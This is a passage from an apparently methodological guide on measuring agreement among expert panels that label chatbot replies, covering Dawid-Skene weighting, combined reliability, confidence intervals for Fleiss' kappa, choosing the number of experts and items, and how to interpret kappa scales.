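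### Giving better experts more weight

If one clinician recovers 97.6% of the intended beliefs and another 66.0%, it seems wasteful to count their votes equally. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a way to weight raters even if nobody knows the correct labels. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used it to label video clips of bored, confused, engaged or frustrated viewers, sets out the steps:

1. Estimate the most likely label for each item from everyone's votes.
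2. Treat those labels as correct and work out how often each rater makes each kind of mistake.
3. Estimate the labels again, taking these error rates into account.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until a stopping rule is met.

The method can learn, for example, that one adviser uses the label "hedges" whenever a reply contains a caveat, and give that adviser's "hedges" labels less weight. But it has to infer this by comparing the adviser's labels with other people's, an approach that *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) likens to a popularity contest.

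Five advisers provide few labels for estimating how often each one mistakes one category for another. With four categories, each adviser has 12 separate error rates, because each intended category can be mistaken for any of the other three. The small data set therefore has only 50 labels for estimating 60 error rates. The full study, with 48 replies and "none of these" as a fifth category, would have 240 labels for 100 error rates. By comparison, Wu and colleagues' clinicians gave 5,184 labels for 270 error rates.

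Even a single accuracy figure per adviser would be imprecise. An adviser who matched 38 of the 48 consensus labels would score 79%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 66% to 88%, so most differences between advisers would be too small to justify weighting their labels unequally.

A simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) gives more encouraging evidence for the method in general. Each item received three, five or seven votes from simulated annotators, and Dawid and Skene's method recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote. Without the adversarial annotators, the advantage fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points. So five votes per item can be enough if the method can estimate each annotator's habits. A simpler weighting scheme in the same simulation helped little with three votes per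 item, probably because each annotator's vote made up a third of the consensus used to score it.

Dawid and Skene's method is also risky for a panel that researchers have chosen for its variety. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) compares it with majority voting in two artificial cases. In the first, most raters were guessing, and the method identified the few experts and was more accurate than the majority. In the second, there were two types of item and some raters were good at only one. The method gave those raters most of the weight and mislabelled the other type. An adviser from a debt charity may be the only person on the panel who understands replies about debt, but if the adviser disagreed with the other four, the method would count this as error.

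Researchers can measure how often each expert's labels for the test materials match the intended categories. They could use those rates to weight the experts' votes on natural replies, but this would reduce the influence of an expert who had a principled objection to the researchers' definitions. It is safer to use the rates to identify anyone who misunderstood the task, and to publish the results with and without that person's labels.

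### The reliability of a combined label

Kappa describes how well one expert's labels predict another's. If a study uses only the panel's combined labels, it matters more whether a second panel of the same size would produce the same combined labels. In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) define this kind of reliability as the chance-corrected agreement between repeated sets of combined ratings. They argue that studies which rely on combined ratings but report only agreement between individuals understate the quality of their data.

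Their example is a set of 353 word pairs that 13 people rated for similarity from 1 to 10. Researchers who use the set rely only on the average rating for each pair. One person's ratings have a reliability of 0.590, while the averages of all 13 people's ratings have a reliability of 0.950. When Wong and Paritosh repeated the whole exercise twice with new raters, the averages from the two rounds had a reliability of 0.940.

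The Spearman-Brown formula predicts this increase. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is

Rₖ = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

For the advisers, with r = 0.51 and k = 5, the formula gives 0.84. This is only a rough guide, because the formula applies to averages and a majority vote isn't one. Wong and Paritosh know of no coefficient for majority votes. The formula is better suited to the share of advisers who put a reply in a given category, because that share is an average of yes/no answers.

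| Category | Kappa for one adviser | Reliability of the share among five advisers | Advisers needed to reach 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees uncritically | 0.52 | 0.85 | 9 |
| Hedges | 0.17 | 0.51 | 44 |
| Corrects | 0.71 | 0.92 | 4 |
| Refuses | 0.78 | 0.95 | 3 |

Like the overall kappa, the figure of 0.84 doesn't show how badly the panel does on hedging. The last column also shows why readers might distrust combined reliability. With 44 advisers, even the hedging labels would be reproducible, although the category's definition would be no clearer. Wong and Paritosh expect some unease about this and recommend reporting both individual and combined reliability. Individual reliability describes the labelling process, so it should carry more weight in a study that tests definitions. Combined reliability matters if the panel's labels will serve as a standard for something else, such as an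 AI judge.

The direct way to measure the reliability of majority labels is to recruit a second panel, calculate its majority labels and compare the two sets using kappa. A study with ten experts could split them into two groups of five. Resampling the labels of a single panel avoids recruiting a second one, but Wong and Paritosh note that it typically works better with 20 or more ratings per item.

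### How many experts must recognise an item before it stays

Researchers who write questionnaires have long used similar panels to decide which items to keep. In the 1960s the psychologists Smith and Kendall used a step called retranslation to build scales for rating job performance. One group wrote examples of behaviour to illustrate each quality, and other people sorted the examples back into the qualities without knowing which quality each was written for. Smith and Kendall dropped examples without clear agreement. Later users of the method have commonly kept an example only if at least 50% to 80% of sorters chose its original quality.

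There is little evidence for any exact threshold. Kafry, Zedeck and Jacobs, in *The scalability of behavioral expectation scales as a function of developmental criteria*, found that varying the required percentage made no difference to how well the items formed a single ordered scale. A successful sort also does not guarantee that a scale will work elsewhere. *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed* tested such a scale outside the setting that produced it. Raters agreed slightly more than with a simpler format, but they were more lenient and worse at distinguishing between people's performance.

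Anderson and Gerbing (1991), in *Predicting the Performance of Measures in a Confirmatory Factor Analysis*, proposed two indices for sorting tasks. The first is the share of judges who choose the intended category, which is the recovery rate for one item. The second subtracts the strongest competitor:

(judges who chose the intended category − judges who chose the most popular other category) / all judges

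A reply with a 4–1 split scores 0.8 on the first index and 0.6 on the second. Splits of 3–2 and 3–1–1 both score 0.6 on the first index. On the second, 3–2 scores 0.2 and 3–1–1 scores 0.4, because the second-place category has two votes in a 3–2 split and each of the other categories has only one in a 3–1–1 split.

The ten replies average 0.78 and 0.56. These figures happen to be almost the same as the averages of 0.79 and 0.57 that Colquitt, Sabey and colleagues (2019) found in *Content Validation Guidelines* for 112 questionnaire scales from leading management journals. The comparison is loose because their judges were about 100 online workers per group, who chose among three definitions, and because the second index falls when the alternatives are similar. Colquitt and colleagues also point out that neither index can detect missing content. For example, every reply in the hedging category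 could pass even if the researchers had forgotten a common way of hedging.

Nursing researchers often use the content validity index. Experts rate each item's relevance on a four-point scale, and the index is the share who choose one of the top two ratings. Under the usual thresholds, set out by Lynn in 1986, all the experts must approve an item if there are five or fewer of them, but with more experts the threshold can fall to about 78%, or seven out of nine. However, experts consider one category at a time, and Howard (2018) points out in *Scale Pretesting* that an item representing two concepts equally well can still get high ratings in such tasks. A sorting task would reveal the overlap between the concepts.

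Howard recommends thresholds based on statistical tests of whether clearly more than half of the judges would choose the intended category. These tests in effect compare the judges' choices with coin tosses. This is stricter than comparing them with random guesses among all the categories, but it makes sense because the main worry is a reply that fits two categories equally well. If five experts each tossed a coin between the intended category and its closest rival, all five would choose the intended one 3% of the time, and at least four would do so 19% of the time. A panel of five would therefore have to be unanimous to reach the conventional 5% level, while in a panel of nine, eight would be enough.

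The table shows what each rule does to replies of different quality, if the experts judge independently.

| Chance that each expert chooses the intended category | At least three of five do | At least four of five do | All five do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the reply fits two categories equally) | 50% | 19% | 3% |
| 78% | 93% | 70% | 29% |
| 90% | 99% | 92% | 59% |

A majority rule keeps half of the completely ambiguous replies, while requiring unanimity throws out four in ten of the very clear ones. With only five experts, no rule avoids both problems. Requiring four of the five to agree is a reasonable compromise for choosing test materials, as long as nobody treats the replies it keeps as proven examples of their intended categories.

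Researchers also can't use the same labels both to choose the replies and to report agreement. If the advisers' study dropped the four replies with 3–2 splits, the recovery rate for the other six would be 90% and kappa would rise from 0.51 to 0.73, even though no adviser had changed a label. Some of those six replies probably scored well by chance, so researchers would need a new panel to find out how clear they are.

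### What happens when researchers drop the contested items

*The Company You Keep*, a study of how models respond to users with "dark triad" traits, used a small panel to check GPT-4o as an automated judge. Three annotators independently labelled each of 55 replies as refusal, reinforcing, corrective or ambivalent. GPT-4o had put roughly equal numbers of these replies in each category, but the annotators did not see its labels. All three belonged to the research team, and the paper acknowledges that at least two outside annotators would have strengthened the check.

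The three experts' labels had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.526. All three experts agreed on 28 of the 55 replies, exactly two agreed on 24, and each gave a different label on the remaining 3. The researchers dropped those 3 replies and compared GPT-4o's labels with the majority label on the other 52. GPT-4o matched the majority on 43 of them (82.7%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.768.

Dropping three replies had a limited effect here. If GPT-4o had been wrong on all three, its score would have been 78.2%, and if it had been right on all three, 83.6%. Any study can report such a range in one sentence, and doing so matters more when more items are dropped. Dropping items is common. For example, *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) uses panels of AI judges to label the behaviour of AI agents, and leaves outputs without a majority out of its main results. If some models produce more contested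 outputs than others, leaving these out could change how the models compare.

The 24 replies with split votes are a bigger issue in the dark triad study, because the comparison with GPT-4o gives a label that one of the three annotators rejected the same weight as a unanimous one. The gap between the two kappas, 0.768 for GPT-4o against the combined labels and 0.526 among the annotators, also overstates how much better GPT-4o agrees with people than they agree with one another. Agreement was easier for GPT-4o, because combined labels are more stable than individual ones and the three most contested replies had been removed. By the logic of the Spearman-Brown formula, a fourth annotator as consistent as the other three would score roughly 0.64 against their combined label. GPT-4o still scored higher than that, but by about half the gap between the two kappas.

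The confusion table is more worrying than the overall score. GPT-4o recognised all 13 refusals but missed six of the 20 replies that most annotators called reinforcing, and those six account for most of its nine errors. Reinforcing replies were the study's main concern, and because GPT-4o missed so many, the estimate that they made up 3.8% of all responses may well be too low.

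## How much kappa depends on the choice of items and experts

The three annotators in the dark triad study had a kappa of 0.526 on 55 replies. Another 55 replies or three other annotators would have given a different figure, because some replies are harder to classify than others and people read definitions differently. A confidence interval can allow for both kinds of uncertainty, but the usual formulas allow only for the choice of items. When Gwet reviewed the formulas for kappa and similar measures in 2008, all of them left out the choice of raters.

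Many studies report agreement without a confidence interval. Zapf and colleagues checked 52 articles that reported kappa or Krippendorff's alpha in five leading epidemiology journals, and 18 gave no interval. Of the other 34, two reported using a bootstrap, the method Zapf and colleagues recommend, and the rest did not name their method.

### A standard error that answers a different question

Fleiss published a standard error with his kappa in 1971, but in 1979 he and two colleagues declared it incorrect and replaced it. The new formula assumes that the experts label at random, which would make the true kappa zero. It is therefore valid only for testing whether the true kappa is zero, and can't show how precise a kappa of 0.51 is.

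The 1979 formula calculates the standard error from the number of items, the number of experts and each category's share of the labels, but not from kappa itself. Two panels that match on all three therefore get the same standard error, even if one agrees about nearly everything and the other about very little. For the ten invented replies, the formula gives 0.059, which puts the advisers' kappa more than eight standard errors above zero. That only rules out random labelling. Using 0.059 to build a 95% interval would be a mistake, because the result, 0.39 to 0.63, is about half the proper width.

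This misuse is common. In 2020 Gwet pointed out that the statistics program SPSS and a package for R both supplied the 1979 standard error, and he tested confidence intervals built from it. He simulated seven raters who sorted 3,500 items into five categories with a kappa of 0.56, then drew 100,000 samples at each of several sizes from 10 to 50 items. A 95% interval should contain the true kappa 95% of the time. Intervals based on the 1979 formula contained it only 56% to 60% of the time, and larger samples did not help. Intervals based on Gwet's own formula contained it 93% of the time with ten items and 95% with 50.

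### An interval for the ten replies

Gwet's formula measures how much kappa would vary if the same experts labelled other items. It gives each item a score, κᵢ*, and these scores average out to kappa. The more they differ from one another, the more kappa depends on which items the researchers happened to choose. In the notation used earlier for the ten replies:

1. Eᵢ = Σⱼ pⱼxᵢⱼ / n is the probability that a random label for item i matches a random label from the whole study.
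2. κᵢ* = [(Aᵢ − Aₑ) − 2(1 − κ)(Eᵢ − Aₑ)] / (1 − Aₑ)
3. The standard error is √{Σᵢ(κᵢ* − κ)² / [N(N − 1)]}.

The term with Eᵢ is there because new items would change the overall shares of the categories, and so chance agreement too.

| Reply | Agreement, Aᵢ | Eᵢ | Score, κᵢ* | Squared distance from kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.300 | 0.955 | 0.199 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.304 | 0.404 | 0.011 |
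| 3 | 0.4 | 0.308 | 0.126 | 0.147 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.316 | 0.388 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.280 | 0.164 | 0.119 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.312 | 0.121 | 0.151 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 0.220 | 1.062 | 0.306 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.240 | 0.490 | 0.000 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 0.160 | 1.142 | 0.401 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.224 | 0.239 | 0.073 |

The squared distances add up to 1.42, so the standard error is √(1.42 / 90), or 0.126. The usual 95% interval, kappa plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 0.26 to 0.76.

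This wide interval is itself approximate. The multiplier 1.96 suits large samples. For ten items, Student's t distribution, which Gwet used in his simulation, gives a multiplier of 2.26 and an interval from 0.23 to 0.79. Moss (2024), in *Measures of Agreement with Multiple Raters*, recommends transforming kappa before calculating the interval and then transforming the limits back. His two transformations give intervals of 0.19 to 0.77 and 0.16 to 0.75 here. In his simulations with ten items, five raters and a true kappa of 0.8, untransformed intervals contained the true value 92% of the time and transformed ones 96% to 97%. With two raters, untransformed intervals contained it only 81% of the time.

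No transformation fully solves the problem. A small set of items can produce only certain values of kappa, and Moss found that these values form a jagged distribution, unlike the smooth curve that the formulas assume. For the advisers, the three unanimous replies account for almost two thirds of the total squared distance, so one more or one fewer unanimous reply would have changed the standard error considerably.

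The interval is also based on the assumption that the ten replies are a random sample, but the researchers wrote them to fit the categories. At best, it applies to agreement on other replies that the same researchers might have written in the same way. It doesn't show how well the advisers would agree on a chatbot's ordinary output.

### Bootstrapping the items

The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated resampling. A computer draws ten replies at random from the original ten, putting each one back before the next draw, so some replies can appear more than once and others not at all. Each reply keeps all five of its labels. The computer calculates kappa for the new set, repeats this a thousand times or more, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results.

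Zapf and colleagues tested the bootstrap in the same 81 scenarios they used to compare kappa with alpha. The scenarios had three, five or ten raters; two, three or five categories; and three levels of agreement. They simulated each one 1,000 times. The bootstrap intervals contained the true kappa close to 95% of the time. Intervals from the 1979 formula usually contained it well under 95% of the time, even in extra runs with up to 1,000 items. The bootstrap did better with more items, and somewhat worse with three raters than with five or ten.

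Krippendorff's bootstrap for alpha, which a popular macro for SPSS and SAS uses, draws from a table of paired labels instead of drawing whole items. When Zapf and colleagues tried it with 100 items, its intervals typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time. They resampled whole items instead, for both Fleiss' kappa and alpha.

They also compared the methods on real data from four pathologists who assessed 50 breast cancer biopsies. For one score with four levels, kappa was 0.52. The 1979 formula gave an interval from 0.45 to 0.60, and the bootstrap gave 0.38 to 0.64.

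All the simulations used at least 50 items. With only ten, a bootstrap resample can miss a category entirely. Only two of the ten replies received any "refuses" labels, and about one resample in nine would contain neither of them, so its kappa would cover only the other three categories.

### One psychologist in nine

Resampling items keeps the same experts, so the interval doesn't include the variation that would come from choosing different experts. In his 2008 paper, Gwet showed how much that choice can matter, using the nine psychologists who judged adolescents' stage of development from 40 images. He recalculated their kappa of 0.62 nine times, leaving out a different psychologist each time.

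| Psychologist left out | Kappa for the other eight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.69 |

Leaving out two at a time gave values from 0.59 to 0.72. All of these figures come from the same 40 images.

Gwet prints every rating, which shows how the ninth psychologist differed from the other eight. Those eight agreed with one another 75% of the time, but the ninth agreed with them only 52% of the time. On seven images the eight were unanimous and the ninth disagreed, choosing the next stage up in six cases. This looks like a consistent difference in where the ninth psychologist drew the lines between stages, rather than carelessness.

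To allow for such differences, Gwet added a second component to the variance, based on how much the raters vary in their chance-corrected agreement with the rest of the panel. For the psychologists, the choice of images contributed a standard error of 0.045 and the choice of raters 0.055. The interval that allowed for the choice of images alone ran from 0.53 to 0.71, and the interval that allowed for both ran from 0.48 to 0.77. Only the narrower interval would have let a researcher show that kappa was above 0.5.

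### Why more items cannot replace more experts

When every expert labels every item, the variance of kappa is roughly

(item variation) / (number of items) + (expert variation) / (number of experts)

Adding items reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of items. If the ninth psychologist tends to choose a later stage, another thousand images would let us measure that tendency very precisely, but we would still not know how many other psychologists share it.

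With Gwet's figures, increasing the images from 40 to 160 would reduce the combined standard error from about 0.07 to 0.06. Keeping 40 images and doubling the psychologists from 9 to 18 would reduce it by the same amount with half as many labels. With five psychologists who varied as much as these nine, kappa would have a margin of error of about 0.14 either way, however many images they rated.

Gwet's simulation shows what happens to an interval that ignores this. He created 100 items and 20 raters, with a true kappa of 0.53, and repeatedly drew samples of both. With five raters, the results were:

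| Items | Share of kappa's variance due to raters | Intervals for items only that contain the true kappa | Intervals for items and raters that contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 91% | 94% |
| 30 | 20% | 90% | 93% |
| 40 | 22% | 90% | 93% |
| 50 | 25% | 87% | 91% |

The intervals that accounted only for the choice of items became less reliable as the sample of items grew, because they narrowed around the kappa of the five sampled raters instead of the kappa of all 20. The decline is probably steeper than it would be in practice, since 50 items were half of all the items available. The simulation also understated the effect of the choice of raters. Its raters were all equally skilled, so they differed only by chance, and they accounted for at most 29% of the variance, compared with about 60% for the real psychologists.

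### When a panel counts as fixed

A confidence interval that accounts only for the choice of items is still correct if nobody intends to generalise beyond the panel. *An Evaluation of the Impact of Design* (Gwet, 2018) distinguishes studies interested only in the participating raters from studies where those raters represent a larger group. Kappa is the same in both cases, but its standard error differs.

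A panel counts as fixed if, for example, the same five advisers will label 5,000 more replies and nobody else will use the categories. The researchers can then claim that these advisers would agree about equally well on similar replies. If they want to claim that financial advisers in general can apply the definitions, they have to account for the variation between advisers. Researchers who test written definitions nearly always want to make the broader claim.

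Even an interval that accounts for variation between raters assumes that the researchers drew them at random from a larger group, which is rarely true of small panels. In the invented study, the researchers deliberately picked advisers from different parts of the profession. If the advisers had all come from one firm, they would probably have varied less than the profession does, and the interval would have been too narrow.

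Items can also be treated as fixed. In the study by Wu and colleagues, nine clinicians labelled all 576 replies in a questionnaire that the researchers then used. A claim about that questionnaire involves no other items, so the main uncertainty is whether nine other clinicians would have labelled the replies in the same way. The published interval for kappa, 0.589 to 0.650, is about as narrow as one would expect from the choice of items alone. If it covers only that, it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of clinicians, which matters most for the questionnaire. The clinicians' recovery rates varied widely, so another nine might well have produced a kappa outside that interval.

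In Fleiss's original example, a new selection of psychiatrists from a pool of 43 rated each patient, so adding patients would have reduced the uncertainty from the choice of psychiatrists as well as from the choice of patients. Moss treats those ratings as interchangeable and calculates a kappa of 0.43, with an interval from 0.31 to 0.54 that largely accounts for the choice of psychiatrists within the pool. Dividing the items among only five advisers would not reduce both uncertainties, because the pool would be too small.

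### Leaving out one adviser at a time

The leave-one-out check that Gwet applied to the psychologists works for any panel in which every expert labels every item. For the ten replies, the result depends on who gave which label, which the table of counts doesn't record. Two invented panels that fit the counts show how much this could matter. In the first, adviser E is in the minority on all seven disputed replies, and each of the others is in the minority once. In the second, each adviser is in the minority two or three times.

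| Adviser left out | Kappa if E dissents every time | Kappa if dissent is spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| A | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| D | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| E | 0.73 | 0.55 |

A table of the agreement between each pair of advisers shows the reason. In the first panel, E agrees with each colleague on four replies out of ten, while every other pair agrees on eight. In the second, the pairs agree on five to eight replies, and no adviser stands out.

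Gwet's 2018 paper turns the leave-one-out figures into a standard error for the choice of experts:

√{[(n − 1) / n] × Σ(kappa without one expert − kappa for the whole panel)²}

The standard error for experts is 0.22 for the first panel and 0.05 for the second. With the standard error for items included, the first panel's interval for kappa runs from about 0 to 1, and the second's from 0.24 to 0.78. A report that gave only the counts and a kappa of 0.51 would not show this difference.

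Both figures are rough. For the nine psychologists, this formula gives 0.073, a third more than the 0.055 from Gwet's earlier method, and one psychologist accounts for nearly three quarters of the variance. The problem is worse with five experts. If one adviser in a random sample of five reads the definitions differently, the share who do so in the population sampled could be anywhere from under 1% to about 72%. With three experts, leaving one out leaves a single pair, so the leave-one-out check adds nothing to the pairwise table.

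Some pair of experts will always have the lowest agreement. With only ten replies, one pair could easily agree on five and another on eight, even if both would agree equally often in the long run. A similar gap in agreement rates would be harder to explain by chance across the 48 replies in the full study.

Bootstrapping the experts is a poor way to deal with having so few of them. A resample of five experts nearly always includes someone twice, and the two copies agree perfectly. If the calculation counts such pairs, average observed agreement for the ten replies rises from 0.64 to about 0.71.

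The full panel's kappa should remain the main result, with the leave-one-out figures beside it. Kappa is 0.07 higher without the ninth psychologist, who is an outlier on this panel, but the next panel may include someone similar.

### More items or more experts on a fixed budget

Recent research on AI evaluation appears to give contradictory advice on how to divide a labelling budget. Some of it favours more people per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated tests of whether one model is better than another. In six of seven data sets, detecting a modest difference with the smallest possible budget required between 5 and 100 labels per item.

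Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, say that earlier simulations of this kind treated the labels on each item as if they came from new people. They instead resampled real data while preserving each rater's habits across items. In a data set of social media comments, this raised the smallest number of labels needed to detect a difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. They recommend more annotators per item, though in that data set one label per item was still most efficient for measuring accuracy. The benefit of many labels per item was clearest for measures that compare the whole spread of opinion on an item.

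Other studies favour more items:

- *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of translation systems were more stable when people rated each document once than when they rated half as many documents twice.
- *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) asked online workers to check explanations of what individual neurons in a network respond to, and one or two raters per input gave the lowest error for most budgets.
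- *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) predicted how panels would label items, mostly for emotion. Spreading labels over more items beat concentrating them in all 15 of the budget settings it tried, and the advantage was statistically significant in 14.

The disagreement is partly about goals. An average score for a system benefits from many items, because errors on single items tend to cancel out. Describing how opinion divides on each item takes many opinions per item. A kappa study needs at least two labels per item to measure agreement.

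These studies also concern the number of labels per item, which can differ from the number of experts. The social media data had 17,280 raters, so even one label per comment drew on many people. But in a panel where everyone labels everything, five labels per item means only five people. Advice to collect fewer labels per item therefore doesn't justify a smaller panel.

For a panel study, the variance formula gives a more direct answer. The invented study has a budget of 240 labels that count towards agreement. If advisers and replies varied as much as Gwet's psychologists and images, the standard error of kappa would be roughly:

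| Design | From the choice of items | From the choice of experts | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 experts, 80 items | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 experts, 48 items | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 8 experts, 30 items | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 10 experts, 24 items | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 20 experts, 12 items | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Three experts are clearly too few for a claim about the profession, but the designs from five to ten hardly differ. The variation in these figures comes from one small study, and they ignore the extra noise per item in a small panel, so they can't be used to pick the exact best number. Ten experts would also leave only 24 items. In the planned proportions, only four of these would be induced replies for each of the four main categories, which is too few to show which categories people confuse. If recruiting and briefing another expert costs more than a few extra labels from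 the existing experts, five to eight is a sensible range. For a fixed panel, only the column for items matters.

*Sample Size Requirements for Interval Estimation of the Kappa Statistic* (Donner and Rotondi, 2010) gives a method for calculating how many items are needed for the lower limit of kappa's confidence interval to reach a chosen value, when several raters use two categories. An R package extends this to as many as five categories (RDocumentation). Users enter the kappa they expect, the limits they want, the expected share of each category and the number of raters, and the package calculates the number of items (Rotondi, *Sample Size Estimation Functions for Studies of Interobserver Agreement*). It doesn't calculate how many experts would represent a profession.

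The expected share of each category affects how precise kappa will be. AgreeStat's *Sample Size Calculations* lists the largest standard error that Fleiss' kappa could have for a given design. With five raters and four categories, this maximum falls only from 0.308 with ten items to 0.282 with 50. It occurs when nearly every item belongs to one category, so that one or two exceptions determine kappa. Balancing the categories avoids this problem and improves precision more than a modest increase in the number of items.

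A pilot study offers a simpler way to choose the number of replies, because the standard error for items shrinks with the square root of their number. If the standard error is 0.126 for ten replies, the advisers would need to label about 60 replies for a margin of 0.10 either way, and about 240 for a margin of 0.05. The planned 48 would give a margin of about 0.12. But the plan is to report induced and natural replies separately, and the margin for the 12 natural replies would be about 0.25, too wide to show whether the advisers agree less on ordinary chatbot output. Increasing the natural replies to 36 would reduce that margin to about 0.13 and require 120 more labels. All these margins apply only to the same five advisers. If other advisers vary as much as Gwet's psychologists, a margin of 0.10 that also covers the choice of experts would require at least 11 advisers, even with unlimited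 replies.

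## Reading a moderate kappa

The five advisers' kappa of 0.51 has a wide margin of error. Even if data from many more replies and advisers had confirmed it exactly, readers would still want to know whether 0.51 is good or bad. Most researchers judge this by looking the figure up on a published scale, and on the most popular one 0.51 counts as "moderate".

### Where the verdicts come from

Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, needed consistent words for how far two neurologists agreed when sorting patient records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists chose the same class for 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients and 48% of the 69 New Orleans patients, which gives Cohen's kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30. Landis and Koch split the range above zero into five equal bands and named them slight, fair,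 moderate (0.41 to 0.60), substantial and almost perfect. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing this one example. They gave no evidence that data become fit for any new purpose when kappa rises from 0.60 to 0.61.

Fleiss used wider bands in a 1981 textbook: poor below 0.40, fair to good from 0.40 to 0.75, and excellent above that. His cut-offs are just as arbitrary. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives another version, by the statistician Douglas Altman, in which "substantial" becomes "good". It also points out that what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used.

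Krippendorff is stricter. He asks for an alpha of at least 0.80 and accepts values from 0.667 to 0.80 only for tentative conclusions. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (2011), he treats alpha as a guide to how far data can be trusted to represent something worth analysing. In his guide to text coding, he adds that unreliable data reduce the chance of reaching valid conclusions. This explains why he wants a high threshold, but not why he chose 0.80 rather than 0.75.

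Psychiatrists used another scale when they tested the DSM-5, the 2013 edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. In *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, a kappa of 0.40 to 0.59 is "good" and 0.60 to 0.79 is "very good".

| Scale | Kappa 0.30 | Kappa 0.51 | Kappa 0.62 | Kappa 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Fair | Moderate | Substantial | Substantial |
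| Altman | Fair | Moderate | Good | Good |
| Fleiss | Poor | Fair to good | Fair to good | Excellent |
| DSM-5 field trials | Questionable | Good | Very good | Very good |
| Krippendorff (for alpha) | Too low | Too low | Too low | Tentative conclusions only |

The choice of scale affects how studies describe their results. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) asked people whether chatbots claimed human traits such as a childhood or a family. Alpha was 0.616 for claims to a personal history. They rated this "poor" because their cut-off was 0.67, but on Landis and Koch's scale it would be "substantial".

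Accepted kappa values also vary with the task. Thomas and colleagues list values from education that researchers reportedly considered acceptable. One scheme lets trainees start observing students' engagement once they reach a kappa of 0.6 with a certified trainer. Kappas between experts and AI models on what a tutor was doing ranged from 0.38 to 0.58.

### What psychiatrists were willing to accept

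In the DSM-5 trials, at 11 academic centres, two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions without knowing of any previous diagnosis. For the 23 diagnoses with enough patients, kappa ranged from about zero to 0.78. Agreement was very good for five diagnoses, good for nine, questionable for six and unacceptable for three.

| Diagnosis in adults | Kappa | Verdict in the trials | Kappa at individual sites |
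|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder | 0.78 | Very good | 0.75 and 0.80 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | Very good | 0.63 and 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | Good | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| Mild neurocognitive disorder | 0.48 | Good | 0.76 and 0.18 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | Questionable | 0.13 to 0.42 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | Questionable | One site only |
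| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | 0.00 | Unacceptable | 0.19 and −0.04 |

The "good" kappa of 0.48 for mild neurocognitive disorder pools two sites with very different results. Clinicians agreed very well at one and hardly at all at the other, so the pooled figure isn't typical of either.

The argument about standards began before the results came out, when members of the DSM-5 team proposed a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6 as a realistic goal and 0.2 to 0.4 as acceptable. They compared psychiatry with the rest of medicine, where doctors who examine the same patient separately may not agree much better. Kappa was between 0.36 and 0.60 for anaemia diagnosed by looking at the lining of the eyelid, and between 0.07 and 0.26 for findings from pelvic examinations.

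Psychiatrists who ran the trials for the DSM's 1980 edition objected that they had achieved an overall kappa of 0.66. The DSM-5 team answered that clinicians in those trials had picked their own patients, and that some of the reported kappas came from three cases or fewer. A critic in Psychiatric Times wrote that accepting kappas of 0.2 to 0.4 would take the profession back more than 30 years.

The result for depression was especially awkward because its criteria had not changed since the previous edition. David Kupfer, the head of the DSM-5 task force, partly blamed symptoms that fluctuate over several weeks and overlap with other disorders (Psychiatric News, 2012). *A rose is a rose is a rose*, an editorial on the trials, called the low reliability "obviously a problem".

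The comparison with other branches of medicine shows that 0.28 is not unusual, but says little about whether it is good enough to act on. A more useful approach is to turn kappa into a prediction. For a yes/no category that makes up a share p of the labels:

- if one rater says yes, another says yes with probability κ + p(1 − κ)
- if one rater says no, another says yes with probability p(1 − κ)

Kappa is the difference between these two probabilities. At the Houston site, where clinicians diagnosed depression in 36% of patients, kappa was 0.25, so a second clinician had a 52% chance of diagnosing depression if the first had, and a 27% chance if the first had not. For "hedges" in the advisers' study, the figures are 44% and 26%. Readers can more easily judge whether agreement is good enough for their purpose from these percentages than from a word like "slight".

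AI researchers shouldn't use the DSM-5 scale to call a panel's kappa of 0.5 good. The two clinicians in the DSM-5 trials saw the same patient on different days and may have heard different things, which would have lowered their agreement. The five advisers all read the same words, so they should agree more.

### How accurate the experts would have to be

If a study has a key, kappa can also be read in terms of how often each expert would have to be right to produce it. In a simple model, there are q equally common categories, and each expert picks the intended one with probability a. Errors fall evenly on the other categories, and one expert's error doesn't make another's more likely.

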